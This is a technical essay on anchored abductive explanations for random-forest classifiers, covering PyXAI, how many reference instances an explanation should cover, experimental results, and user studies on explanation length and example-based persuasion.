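Audemard and his co-authors also develop the PyXAI library, but it doesn't appear to offer anchored explanations. Its documentation for random forests, *Class ExplainerRF (extends Explainer)*, lists methods for subset-minimal, minimum-size, majoritary and user-weighted explanations, among others, but none takes reference instances as input. PyXAI's *Release Notes* mention no such method up to version 2.0.0. *Papers*, the publication list of the EXPEKCTATION research project, which supported the work, has no later title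 on anchored explanations up to 2025. The code for the original experiments is in the paper's supplementary material.

The closest option in PyXAI is the coverage reason, an abductive explanation whose coverage is not strictly contained in that of any other. Cooper and Amgoud give an algorithm for finding one. It starts with any abductive explanation, looks for another that covers all the same instances and more, and repeats the search until there is none. According to PyXAI, a coverage reason may have far more conditions than a subset-minimal explanation, and it also doesn't take the explainee's labels into account.

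When k is small, majoritary reasons are a practical substitute for the full search. For each group of k supporting references, one can check in polynomial time whether the literals they share guarantee the decided class in more than half of the trees. If they do, and they cover no opposing reference, those literals form a k-anchored explanation. If every group fails, a k-anchored explanation may still exist, because some sufficient sets, such as {a} in the forest of three trees, don't guarantee that class in a majority of the trees.

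These guarantees also depend on a correct translation of the classifier into logic. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues reported in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* that PyXAI returned incorrect explanations. PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* and confirmed one error, which occurred when equal numbers of trees voted for each class. They consider such ties infrequent and have corrected the error.

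The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies to different definitions. In their example, a forest gives the positive class when A is over 5 and either A is at most 30 or B is false. For an instance with A = 25 and B false, PyXAI treats {A over 5, B false} as subset-minimal because neither condition is redundant. The critics fix attributes at their exact values, and A = 25 is enough on its own, so they consider B redundant. Anyone testing a program for anchored explanations has to choose a definition first, because the choice affects how many references an explanation can cover.

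## How many reference instances should an explanation cover?

The search for an anchored explanation can stop at a level k that the explainee chose in advance, or continue to the highest possible k. Audemard and colleagues define both rules but do not say when to use each.

A preset k suits an explainee with a definite standard, such as a loan officer who wants an explanation to fit at least five applicants she knows. But she has to choose k before she knows how many cases an explanation can cover. No explanation will qualify if she sets it too high, and she may receive a weakly supported one when a much better one exists if she sets it too low. Choosing the largest possible k avoids both problems, but it is right only if every additional case makes the explanation more convincing to her, however long the explanation becomes.

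### Rules that take length into account

Suppose that a bank refuses an applicant, and that explanations of different lengths can cover at most the following numbers of supporting references:

| Literals | Supporting references covered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 |

Explanations with five to eight literals also cover at most eight references, so they have no advantage over explanations with four. With k preset to 5, the method may return an explanation from any of the last three rows. With the largest k, it returns an explanation with at least nine literals, more than twice the four needed to cover eight references.

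Three other rules would take length into account. They are suggestions that go beyond the published definitions of anchored explanations:

- *Largest k, then fewest literals.* Among the most anchored explanations, choose the shortest. In the example it has nine literals. Length only breaks ties here, so the rule suits an explainee for whom one more familiar case outweighs any amount of reading.
- *Largest k within a length limit.* With a limit of four literals, the best explanation covers eight references. This suits an explainee who can take in a certain number of conditions and doesn't mind length up to that point. If the limit is too low, there may be no explanation at all.
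- *All undominated pairs of k and length.* A pair is undominated if no other explanation is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The table above is such a list. This rule needs no assumption about how the explainee weighs length against familiarity, but she has to compare several explanations and choose one herself.

Each rule needs only a small change to the search. A limit of L literals requires a constraint that at most L selector variables are true. Repeating the search with L = 1, 2, 3 and so on produces the full list, which is complete once k reaches the highest value possible with no limit on literals. The clauses that block insufficient candidates remain valid across runs.

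### Length and support in credit scoring

Similar rules already exist for sample-based explanations. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, explained a model's predictions of loan defaults for about 10,000 people in a dataset from FICO, a credit-scoring company. An explanation's support is the number of people in the dataset who meet its conditions. Chen and colleagues first computed a shortest explanation for each person. They then looked for the one with the most support at that length, and finally allowed one or two extra conditions:

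| Explanation | Average number of conditions | Share with support under 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A shortest one | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| The shortest one with the most support | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Most support, one extra condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Most support, two extra conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Choosing well among the shortest explanations halves the share with little support without making them longer. Allowing one extra condition removes most of the remaining poorly supported explanations, and allowing a second helps much less. If anchored explanations behave similarly, a limit slightly above the minimum length would be a sensible default. They may not, because proven explanations can be far longer than three conditions.

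Chen and colleagues' online tool took another approach, in effect presetting k and then minimizing length. It returned the shortest explanation with a support above 10. If it found none, it allowed more conditions and then lowered the required support to 5. In the example above, with k preset to 5, this approach would choose three literals that cover seven references, which looks like the best trade-off in that table. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later account of the tool, gives little justification for the threshold of 10, mentioning only that other papers on local explanations inspired it.

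### How much support random forests allow

Audemard and colleagues measured how large k can get for random forests. They took 14 public datasets, reduced to two classes where necessary, and trained ten forests of 100 trees on each. They drew 5%, 10% or 20% of the training instances at random as references and used the recorded labels in place of an explainee's knowledge. They then picked ten test instances for each forest, or 100 per dataset, and spent up to 60 seconds searching for a most anchored explanation of each.

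The three figures in each cell below are for 5%, 10% and 20%. The average k and time include only instances for which the search found an explanation with k of at least 1.

| Dataset | Conditions | Instances with k ≥ 1 (%) | Average k | Average time (s) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance | 28 | 92 / 98 / 100 | 4.9 / 9.2 / 17.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| compas | 70 | 50 / 48 / 32 | 6.3 / 6.6 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
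| breasttumor | 115 | 66 / 76 / 88 | 1.7 / 2.5 / 3.6 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| cleveland | 663 | 94 / 96 / 98 | 4.1 / 7.9 / 13.6 | 1.5 / 2.9 / 6.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| wine | 851 | 74 / 86 / 94 | 1.9 / 2.6 / 3.8 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| arrowhead | 879 | 82 / 82 / 82 | 2.8 / 6.2 / 11.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 6.3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| australian | 1,564 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 6.1 / 10.2 / 16.6 | 44.1 / 53.0 / 55.7 | 54 / 74 / 86 |
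| biodegradation | 5,731 | 92 / 90 / 90 | 2.5 / 3.1 / 4.3 | 40.8 / 51.3 / 59.8 | 52 / 67 / 90 |
| dexter | 7,893 | 70 / 72 / 74 | 2.5 / 3.2 / 4.3 | 14.3 / 33.1 / 51.4 | 6 / 22 / 56 |
| spambase | 15,006 | 74 / 64 / 70 | 1.6 / 1.9 / 2.5 | 60.0 / 60.0 / 58.7 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| gisette | 24,465 | 82 / 86 / 90 | 2.6 / 2.5 / 2.0 | 60.0 / 60.0 / 60.0 | 82 / 86 / 90 |
| mnist38 | 32,639 | 83 / 88 / 81 | 1.0 / 1.1 / 1.1 | 60.0 / 60.0 / 60.0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
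| christine | 43,588 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 / – / – | 60.0 / – / – | 10 / 14 / 73 |

The table omits the fourteenth dataset, divorce, because its published averages are hard to reconcile with its size. At 20%, its explanations reportedly covered 32.8 supporting references on average. But 20% of its 170 instances is 34, and only about 17 of those could support any one decision, since the classes are almost equal in size.

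Every search finished on the six datasets with fewer than 1,000 conditions, so their values of k are exact. Anchoring worked well on cleveland, a heart disease dataset. At 20% there were between 55 and 60 references, roughly half of them in each class, and the best explanation covered 13.6 on average, nearly half of those that could have supported the decision. On wine, the best explanation covered 3.8 out of about ten. An explainee who preset k to 5 would therefore probably get an explanation on cleveland but not on wine, which is a good reason not to use the same k for every application.

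For the larger forests, the average k is mostly a lower bound. Every search on mnist38, which contains images of the digits 3 and 8, ran out of time. Its average of about 1 is the best the solver found in a minute, and more support may be possible. On gisette, the average falls as the number of references grows. The time limit probably explains this too, since more references mean a larger formula to solve, and every search that found an anchored explanation there timed out before it could rule out a better one.

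The zeros for christine also need careful interpretation. At 5%, the search proved that 90 of the 100 instances had no explanation with k of at least 1. At 20%, it proved this for only 27 and left the other 73 undecided.

In the rows without timeouts, every percentage of instances with k of at least 1 is an even number, which would be very unlikely with 100 separate instances. There may have been only 50, each counted twice, in which case the percentages are less certain than they look.

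The paper's main text doesn't report the lengths of the explanations or any test with people, so we can't tell from it how many literals each additional reference adds, or whether people find an explanation that covers 14 references more convincing than one that covers four.

### Why more references can help or hurt

Between the smallest and the largest reference set, the share of instances with an anchored explanation rose from 74% to 94% on wine and fell from 50% to 32% on compas. Both are possible because references differ in what they can do to the largest k. Adding a single reference has these effects:

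| New reference | Classifier puts it in the decided class | Classifier puts it in the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | k stays the same or rises by 1 | no effect |
| Opposing | k stays the same or falls | no effect |

The right-hand column shows no effect because an abductive explanation can't cover such references. A supporting reference can't lower k, because every explanation that was anchored before is still anchored. An opposing reference can only disqualify explanations, so it can't raise k, but a single one can lower k by any amount if it disqualifies the only well-supported explanation.

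As the reference set grows, an explanation's expected support grows in proportion, but its chance of avoiding every opposing reference shrinks exponentially. Suppose each new reference has a 10% chance of supporting a given explanation and a 1% chance of disqualifying it. With 50 references, the explanation would cover five supporting ones on average and have a 61% chance of still being anchored. With 200, it would cover 20 on average, but the chance would drop to 13%.

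This may be what happened on compas, which records whether American defendants reoffended, though Audemard and colleagues didn't test it. The forests for compas have the lowest F1 score, a measure of accuracy, at 61%. Low accuracy alone can't be the reason, because breasttumor's score is almost as low, at 63%, and its share of anchored explanations rises. The effect depends on whether the forest contradicts the references, which came from the training data. Forests usually fit their training data closely.

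Compas may be an exception because it describes 6,172 people with only about 70 conditions. Many of these people probably satisfy exactly the same conditions, although some reoffended and others did not. A classifier has to assign them all the same class, so it is wrong about some. If an opposing reference matches the instance x in every condition, x has no anchored explanation at any level.

The average k on compas rises from 6.3 to 8.6, but it excludes instances without an anchored explanation, which become more common. If they are counted as zero, the average falls from about 3.2 to 2.8. The share of instances with an anchored explanation falls from 50% to 32%, though this fall is uncertain. The difference is 2.6 standard errors if the two figures are treated as independent samples of 100 instances, and 1.9 if each sample has only 50 distinct instances.

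Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, found a similar rise and fall in the FICO data for sample-based explanations with at most four conditions. On average, the best explanation covered 18 cases when they used 100, 30 when they used 1,000, and 22 when they used 10,000. The effect should be weaker for anchored explanations, because the only cases in the other class that can disqualify them are those the classifier gets wrong. Sample-based explanations have no proof behind them, so any case in the other class can disqualify them.

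Peng and colleagues then allowed up to 15% of the covered cases to belong to the other class. With 1,000 cases, this raised the average number covered from 30 to 156, though the computation took about 40 minutes instead of less than two. An explainee who isn't quite certain of her labels could relax the ban on opposing references in the same way, but she would have to accept a reason that also applies to about 23 cases she would decide differently.

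### Near-duplicates and chosen references

Two references that are almost identical provide little more support than one, but both count toward k. In the earlier example with the function a or (b and c), {b, c} was better anchored than {a} because it covered two references instead of one. But those two, 0110 and 0111, differ only in the fourth condition, which does not affect the function's value. If they count as one case, the two explanations are equally well anchored, and {a} is shorter.

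One remedy is to group similar references and count the groups an explanation covers. The search then needs one more variable per group, which can be true only if the explanation covers at least one member of that group. Someone also has to decide which references are similar enough to group.

Another remedy is to show the explainee the covered cases and let her judge. Chen and colleagues' tool displays the five covered cases that share the most conditions with the current case. These are easy to compare with the current case, but they are likely to resemble one another, so she may not see how varied the covered cases are.

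In the display that Chen and colleagues print, the model predicts default for all five cases, but one of them turned out to be a good risk. That case still counts toward the explanation's support because their method compares cases by the model's predictions. An explainee who judges cases by their actual outcomes would treat it as an opposing reference, which would disqualify the explanation.

The level also depends on who chooses the references. By definition the explainee supplies them, but few refused applicants know dozens of earlier cases, so in practice the bank might supply them. It could first pick the explanation it prefers, then list 50 past applicants who fit it and whom it was right to refuse, leaving out everyone it should have accepted. The explanation would be 50-anchored and its proof would be valid, but the applicant would not know how often the same reason leads to a wrong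 refusal. An applicant who wants to contest the decision can likewise name only opposing cases.

A random sample that both sides accept before the decision would prevent this. It would also help to report how many supporting references there were in total, since covering five out of ten means much more than covering five out of 1,000. Even a random sample favors the classifier if it comes from the training data, as it did in the experiment. The classifier has already learned from those cases and will probably contradict an explainee's own cases more often.

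### What to tell an explainee when k = 0

A search that finds no explanation with k of at least 1 may have failed for several reasons, and the explainee needs to know which one applies:

- *The search ran out of time.* On spambase at 20%, this happened for 24 of the 100 instances. She should hear that the answer is unknown.
- *No explanation covers any of her supporting references.* None of her cases is comparable to x on the conditions that fix the decision. She may simply have supplied too few. On wine, the share of such instances fell from 26% to 6% as the number of references grew from about five to about 20, though some of them may have belonged to the next group.
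- *Every explanation that covers a supporting reference also covers an opposing one.* She should see an opposing reference, because it is a case in which the classifier contradicts her and for which it would have the same reason.
- *She has labelled x itself, or a case with exactly the same conditions, with the other class.* This rules out even level 0, so she should hear that she and the classifier disagree about this very case.

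The last situation is easy to detect by comparing x with the opposing references. Repeating the search without the clauses that exclude opposing references distinguishes the second situation from the third. If the repeated search finds an explanation with k of at least 1, the opposing references were the obstacle.

An explanation at level 0 may be of little use. The full description of x usually qualifies, and according to *Nothing Else Matters*, a rule that only the explained case meets is perfectly precise but useless. When k = 0, a method can't use the number of references to choose among explanations, so it should use another criterion, such as length or coverage. It should also state that no known case supports the result.

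When Chen and colleagues' tool finds no explanation with enough support, it reports that the case is an outlier. This is reasonable when the case is compared with 10,000 people, but if the explainee has supplied only 20 cases, her list may just as well be missing similar ones.

If the obstacle is an opposing reference and the explainee is right about it, the classifier has made a mistake, and correcting it may be more useful than finding another explanation. According to EXPEKCTATION's *Softwares*, PyXAI has algorithms that correct tree-based models whose predictions conflict with what the user knows.

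## Do people find shorter explanations more convincing?

Formal work on explanations usually treats short as better, on the ground that people have limited attention and memory. One version of the argument starts from the finding that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, note that this limit may count against very long explanations but leaves open whether people prefer three facts to six. Experiments disagree about such questions, partly because they measure different things:

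- *Preference* is which explanation people choose or rate more highly.
- *Effort* is how much time or work an explanation costs them.
- *Understanding* is how well they can use it, for example to classify new cases.
- *Belief* is whether they think that the explanation, or the decision it supports, is right.

Belief is closest to convincingness. A refused applicant may find a one-line explanation easy to read but not accept it as a good reason for the refusal.

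### Fewer reasons for a meeting schedule

The clearest result in favor of short explanations comes from a study of meeting schedules. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that they and three coworkers had to attend two meetings. A system had scheduled one meeting in the afternoon and the other in the evening. Participants saw two explanations of why this schedule was better than holding the meetings at noon and in the afternoon. An explanation's length was the number of attendees' preferences it cited.

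| Lengths compared | Participants | Found the shorter one easier to understand | Would sooner give the shorter one to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 64 | 41 (64.1%) | 41 (64.1%) |
| 2 and 4 | 63 | 51 (81.0%) | 49 (77.8%) |

Chance alone would not easily produce any of the four majorities, and the preference is stronger when the difference in length is larger. Still, more than a third of the first group chose the longer explanation. The study used only one scenario, and each participant judged only one pair. Participants chose which explanation was easier to understand, but the study didn't test whether they understood it or have them say which one they believed.

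The result carries over fairly well to redundant literals. In Rachmut and colleagues' framework, an explanation lists costs that the alternative schedule would cause, and it is valid once those costs add up to at least the cost of the actual schedule. Suppose the actual schedule costs 2, and the alternative would cost 3 because of one constraint and 2 because of another. The first constraint is enough to show that the alternative is no better, so the second is redundant. However, such a proof rules out only one alternative, while an abductive explanation has to rule out every counterexample.

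### Six features instead of three

Ramon and colleagues found the opposite preference using conjoint analysis, a market research method. People choose repeatedly between products that differ in several ways, and a statistical model estimates how much each difference affects their choices. In this study, participants chose between explanations of algorithms' decisions. Each choice offered one explanation with three features and one with six. The two also differed in format and in how specific their features were.

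In the first study, 216 people judged explanations of online advertisements and of refused loans. In both settings, they preferred explanations with six features to those with three. In the fitted model, six features scored 0.324 for advertisements and 0.461 for loans, while three features scored −0.324 and −0.461. Under the logit model usual for such studies, an average respondent would choose the longer of two otherwise similar explanations about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans.

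The second study divided 960 people among four situations in which either a mortgage or a small laptop loan was granted or refused. People preferred explanations with six features in every situation except refused laptop loans, where the difference was not significant. In the first study, a more reflective thinking style, as measured by a short test, made no detectable difference to the length people preferred.

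The type of explanation sometimes mattered more than its length. A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would have led to a different decision. For advertisements, the gap between this type and a list of the features that favored the decision was nearly twice the gap between six features and three.

These results show that six features are not too many for most people, but they don't show that people want redundant literals. The researchers wrote the explanations for invented customers, and none of the explanations guaranteed a decision. A list of three important features may have looked incomplete. Respondents said what they would prefer in the customer's place, so none of them had a loan at stake.

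### What the additional text contains

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, varied the content of explanations as well as their length. They worked with a system that derives conclusions by logical proof, for example that a ship is fishing illegally, and turns the proof into text. Three simplifications can shorten the text:

- remove repetition and trivial logical steps;
- remove the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion;
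- remove background facts.

In one scenario, the shorter text says that a ship is transferring its catch to another vessel without permission. The longer text adds the rule that a ship doing this is fishing illegally.

The researchers recruited 123 members of the public and analyzed answers from 111. Each participant rated both explanations in each of six pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows average ratings for five of the nine comparisons, with the shorter version first.

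| What the longer version adds | "I understand why" | Satisfying | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5.35 / 5.97 | 5.09 / 5.74 | 5.18 / 5.97 |
| Rules and background facts | 5.34 / 6.44 | 4.95 / 6.24 | 5.27 / 6.22 |
| Background facts, when neither version has rules | 5.58 / 6.08 | 5.05 / 5.83 | 5.70 / 6.10 |
| Background facts, when both versions have rules | 6.00 / 6.23 | 5.77 / 5.71 | 5.83 / 5.94 |
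| Repetition and trivial steps | 5.73 / 5.84 | 5.57 / 5.14 | 5.70 / 5.46 |

Adding rules raised all three ratings. Background facts had a clear benefit only when the rules were missing, perhaps because readers then used the facts to work out the connection themselves. But the comparisons used different scenarios, which could also explain this pattern.

Repetition made explanations seem more detailed and more complete (p = 0.018 for each), but not more satisfying or trustworthy, although Blom and colleagues describe all five differences in this comparison as insignificant. About 65% of participants said the repetitive version added no helpful information. In another scenario, the longer version explained a forecast heatwave partly by stating that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25 degrees, which participants dismissed as common sense.

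Five people with a defense background also took part, too few for statistical analysis. They mostly rated the longer explanations higher too, but complained about repeated facts and obvious steps. One of them valued the definition of illegal fishing because people wouldn't expect that it needn't involve any fish.

The study is more relevant to abductive explanations than the conjoint study because its texts came from proofs. A bare list such as "no permanent contract, unpaid loan" omits the rule that connects it to the decision, which is that the classifier refuses every possible applicant with both characteristics. Stating this rule makes the text longer without adding a literal. The ratings support adding the rule, but not adding conditions that others already imply, such as "salary over 20" beside "salary over 30", which are similar to the remark about 35 degrees.

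This difference in content may explain why people preferred short explanations of schedules and longer explanations of illegal fishing. A cost that the proof doesn't need only adds reading, while a missing rule leaves the reader unsure why the facts matter. But the studies also asked different questions, and leaving material out can make an explanation both easier to understand and less satisfying.

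### What people can do with an explanation

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people predict a system's decisions, which ratings can't show. They used invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind of organism, participants first saw two examples that belonged to a class, such as slow-growing cacti, with an explanation of each. They then classified six new examples without explanations. The study used their accuracy to measure understanding and their answer times to measure effort.

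The explanations came in four versions. The default listed all the facts the rule used. The second clustered facts that led to the same result, so "lives in water" became "lives in water or mud". The third removed facts that made no difference among the examples, and the fourth did both.

Participants who saw clustered explanations made fewer errors than those who saw the default version, both without removal (p = 0.009) and with it (p = 0.016). Removal alone did not significantly reduce errors.

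People who saw explanations with details removed and the rest clustered answered faster than those who saw the default version (p = 0.018) or clustering alone (p = 0.017). Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removing details reduces effort, but their evidence comes from explanations that were also clustered. They report no significant gain in speed for removal alone, which only 15 people saw.

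The results need replication. The study reports 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97, with 44 of them in one group. The overall test for accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The versions made no significant difference to participants' confidence in their answers and no difference to how useful they found the explanations, so people can perform better with an explanation without finding it more useful.

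Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing sets of sufficient conditions, because each default explanation listed facts that together guaranteed the class. But the removed facts were not provably redundant. Take the rule that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. If all the flowers in the experiment have spiky leaves, the shorter explanation leaves that fact out, which makes it only a sample-based explanation. An abductive explanation would have to keep the fact, unless the domain theory implies that all flowers have spiky leaves.

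Clustering, by contrast, widens a condition while keeping the guarantee, as inflated explanations do. "Lives in water or mud" covers more flowers than "lives in water", although it takes more words. The experiment therefore suggests that people may learn more from wider conditions than from fewer. The rules had only six attributes, so the experiment can't show what happens with explanations of 40 literals.

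### One, two or three features

How short can an explanation be before people notice that something is missing? Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, ran an online study in early 2024 in which 280 people judged explanations of credit risk predictions. The explanations named one, two or three features and came in three forms:

- *Plain:* because X, the prediction is P.
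- *Counterfactual:* if X had been different, the prediction would have changed from P to Q.
- *Complex counterfactual:* a counterfactual with an additional "even if" clause about changes that would leave the prediction as it is.

Each participant saw only one form, but with different numbers of features. When the researchers pooled the forms, explanations with two features seemed the most understandable, followed closely by those with three, while those with one seemed the least. The share of participants who found the explanation detailed enough rose with the number of features, from about 35% for one to 50% for two and 60% for three.

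The best number of features depended on the form of the explanation. Each additional feature made plain explanations more understandable and complex counterfactuals less so, but made little difference to ordinary counterfactuals. The researchers call two features the "sweet spot" for understandability, but plain explanations, which look most like abductive explanations, were still becoming more understandable at three.

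The figures are preliminary, and some are inconsistent. Liedeker and colleagues report that more than 80% of participants found explanations with several features understandable, but they report no more than about 75% for any form of explanation, or for any combination of form and number of features. The order of the results is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

The plain explanations also resemble abductive explanations only in form. LIME chose the features that seemed to matter most, without proving that they were enough to guarantee the prediction. A participant who doubted a one-feature explanation may have been right, since other features could well have changed the prediction. In an abductive explanation, one literal may be enough, but the explanation looks the same. Someone who reads "because the applicant has an unpaid loan" can't tell whether that fact has been proved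 sufficient. It therefore makes sense to say, before giving a very short abductive explanation, that no other fact could have changed the decision.

### Why a longer explanation can seem more likely to be true

Psychologists have studied the effect of simplicity on belief mostly with causal explanations that people give one another, and Blom and colleagues review several of these experiments. When Lombrozo asked people to explain symptoms of invented alien diseases, they generally favored simpler explanations, but chose the more probable one when they knew the probabilities, even if it was more complex. But when Zemla and colleagues collected everyday explanations from websites, people rated the explanations higher if they were longer and contained more causal mechanisms, apparently because people wanted enough causes to make the effect seem inevitable.

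Johnson and colleagues offer a theory that can account for both results. They propose that people treat the simplicity of an explanation H as a sign that its prior probability P(H) is high, and its complexity as a sign that it would produce the evidence E, so that P(E | H) is high. If two independent diseases each affect one person in ten, only one person in a hundred has both, so a single disease is more likely before considering the symptoms. But two diseases have more ways to produce all the symptoms.

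Neither reason should apply to an abductive explanation if the reader trusts it. Its literals are recorded facts about the case rather than guesses about hidden causes, so P(H) = 1. They also guarantee the decision, so P(E | H) = 1. Both equalities hold for any number of literals, so a rational reader who accepts the record and the proof would have no reason to believe a longer explanation more or less than a shorter one.

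Doubt about either of them brings length back in:

- *The record may be wrong.* If each recorded fact has an independent 1% chance of error, an explanation with one literal is true of the applicant with a probability of 99%, and one with ten literals with a probability of about 90%. This favors short explanations.
- *The reader may not trust the proof.* She then has to judge for herself whether the facts are enough, and more facts may make the decision seem more inevitable. This favors long ones, even if the added literals are redundant.

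The added literals can thus make an explanation more convincing without making it better. Blom and colleagues' trustworthiness ratings only partly fit this possibility, because rules raised trust but repetition did not. Liedeker and colleagues also asked participants whether the model's prediction was accurate, and report that the answers followed much the same pattern as the other ratings. The model was right in only 67% of cases, so if more features make its predictions seem more accurate in general, they also make its mistakes seem more accurate.

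Blom and colleagues review two other effects that favor longer explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people want complex events to have complex explanations. Satisfaction rose with the complexity of the explanation even for simple events, but it rose faster for complex ones. People may therefore want more than one literal in the explanation of a refused mortgage, even if one is enough for the proof. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people liked concrete details even when they considered those details causally irrelevant. Blom and colleagues' participants were less tolerant of common-sense facts, and the reason for this difference is still unclear.

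None of the experiments described here showed people proven abductive explanations of a trained classifier's decisions. A direct test could take a decision with subset-minimal explanations of several lengths, show each participant one of them, and tell some participants that the listed facts guarantee the decision. If only the participants who weren't told this found longer explanations more convincing, they would be using length as a substitute for the proof. The test would also need versions with redundant literals added, because a longer subset-minimal explanation contains different facts from a shorter one, not just more of them.

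### When a longer explanation is worth the effort

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, judge explanations by their use to the listener. In their theory, the listener faces a decision whose best outcome depends on facts about the world that he doesn't fully know. An explanation changes his beliefs, and with them his choice. Its goodness is the improvement in his expected reward:

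goodness = expected reward with the explanation − expected reward without it.

The speaker also takes into account what the explanation costs to produce and process, which may depend on its length or obscurity. She aims for the highest usefulness minus cost. It follows that a longer explanation is the better choice when

usefulness of the longer − usefulness of the shorter > cost of the longer − cost of the shorter.

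Limited attention enters this comparison as a cost, but it doesn't settle the outcome.

One of their examples is a thatched house that caught fire during a drought. A neighbor, Bob, asks why. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought, and Bob at first has no reason to think one cause more likely than the other, so "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are equally informative. But if Bob has a thatched roof himself and is wondering whether to replace it, only the first answer helps him decide. If he is also considering a move to a wetter region, he can use both causes, which justifies a longer answer that names both.

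The same comparison applies to the function a or (b and c), for which 1111 has the explanations {a} and {b, c}. Suppose a loan officer uses an explanation to settle later applications without consulting the system. Among the next 100 applicants, a is true of 10, and b and c are both true of 40. If each settled application saves her a minute and each literal takes two minutes to learn, she saves a net 10 − 2 = 8 minutes with {a} and 40 − 4 = 36 with {b, c}. The longer explanation is better for her, although {a} covers more of the possible rows. Anchoring is also useful in practice, because an explanation that covers many of the cases she already knows will probably cover many similar ones later.

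Length can also matter because listeners draw inferences from what an explanation omits. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether he should also apologize for forgetting Charlie's birthday. A friend tells him that Charlie is cross "because you were late". Bob already knew about this cause, but he now concludes that the birthday didn't matter, because his friend would have mentioned it if it had.

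A reader who interprets an abductive explanation in this way can draw a false conclusion, even if the explanation is minimal. In the worked example, {a, not-c} explains why 1000 is in class 1. A reader who sees only this explanation may infer that b played no part and that making c true would reverse the decision. But no single change reverses this decision, because other sets of facts are also sufficient. Showing those sets, or at least mentioning that they exist, would prevent the mistake but make the text longer.

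The theory needs some adjustment before it can apply to classifiers. Harding and colleagues assume that "because" names a cause, but an abductive explanation doesn't have to name one. They discuss a well-known example of the difference, in which a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. If the pills always work, taking them is sufficient for the result, and this explanation is very short, with only one literal. But it doesn't explain the result, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without the pills either. A reader who notices this will reject the explanation even though it is short and its proof is sound.

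## Do familiar examples make people accept a decision, and should they?

Anchoring is meant to persuade. Audemard and colleagues reason that formal methods are strong on fidelity and example-based methods on persuasibility, so combining them should provide both. They want explanations convincing enough to justify using opaque models in safety-critical applications. Justifying that use requires more than persuasion, because a convincing explanation of a wrong decision can do harm.

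### The argument for anchoring

The argument has four premises:

- People judge new cases by comparing them with cases they know.
- An explanation that fits known cases, with no known exceptions, is more convincing than one that doesn't.
- The more known cases an explanation fits, the more convincing it is.
- The explainee notices that it fits them.

Audemard and colleagues state the premise about comparison, citing research on human reasoning. The next two premises are implicit in their definitions, which ban explanations from covering opposing references and rank them by how many supporting references they cover. They don't discuss whether the explainee notices the fit, but the argument fails if she doesn't. A k-anchored explanation is only a set of literals, so a loan officer who reads "income over 30, no unpaid loan" sees none of her own cases. She may not remember which of them met both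 conditions, so a program would have to show them to her.

The premise about comparison has the most support. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) survey methods that explain a model's output with real training cases. They cite psychological work on how people use examples to understand, explain and argue. They note, for instance, that someone learning a new video game draws on similar games. They also report that user studies have generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation.

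Those studies tested a different kind of explanation, in which the user sees a case that resembles her own. Poché and colleagues point out that people may not know why a method considers two cases similar. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think the color matters when the model relies on the shape. An anchored explanation has the advantage of naming the conditions that matter. But the cases it covers may not look similar to the user, because they only have to match x on those conditions. In the worked example, {a, not-c} covers 1101, which differs from x = 1000 in two of the four conditions.

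None of the experiments described here varied how many of a person's own cases an explanation covered, so the premise about numbers remains untested. Researchers could test it directly by showing people the same explanation with two, five or 14 covered cases, for both right and wrong decisions.

### How examples affect judgments of errors

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) ran three user studies with a neural network and its "twin", a case-based system that finds training cases to explain the network's classifications. Only some participants saw these examples, and the error rate ranged from 3% to 60%. Participants were asked how correct and reasonable each classification was, and about the system as a whole, including how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were with it. The examples affected only how people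 perceived errors.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 participants in total, in which people judged misclassifications to be more correct when they saw examples. When the classifier's error rate exceeded 4%, participants trusted it less and found it less correct and less reasonable.

The examples may have changed how people judged individual errors without deceiving them. Most people can see when an MNIST digit has the wrong label. An image of a similar digit may show them why the network confused a 9 with a 4, which makes the mistake easier to forgive. Nobody can see from a loan application whether the applicant will repay, so a loan officer would be less likely to notice if an example made a wrong decision look right.

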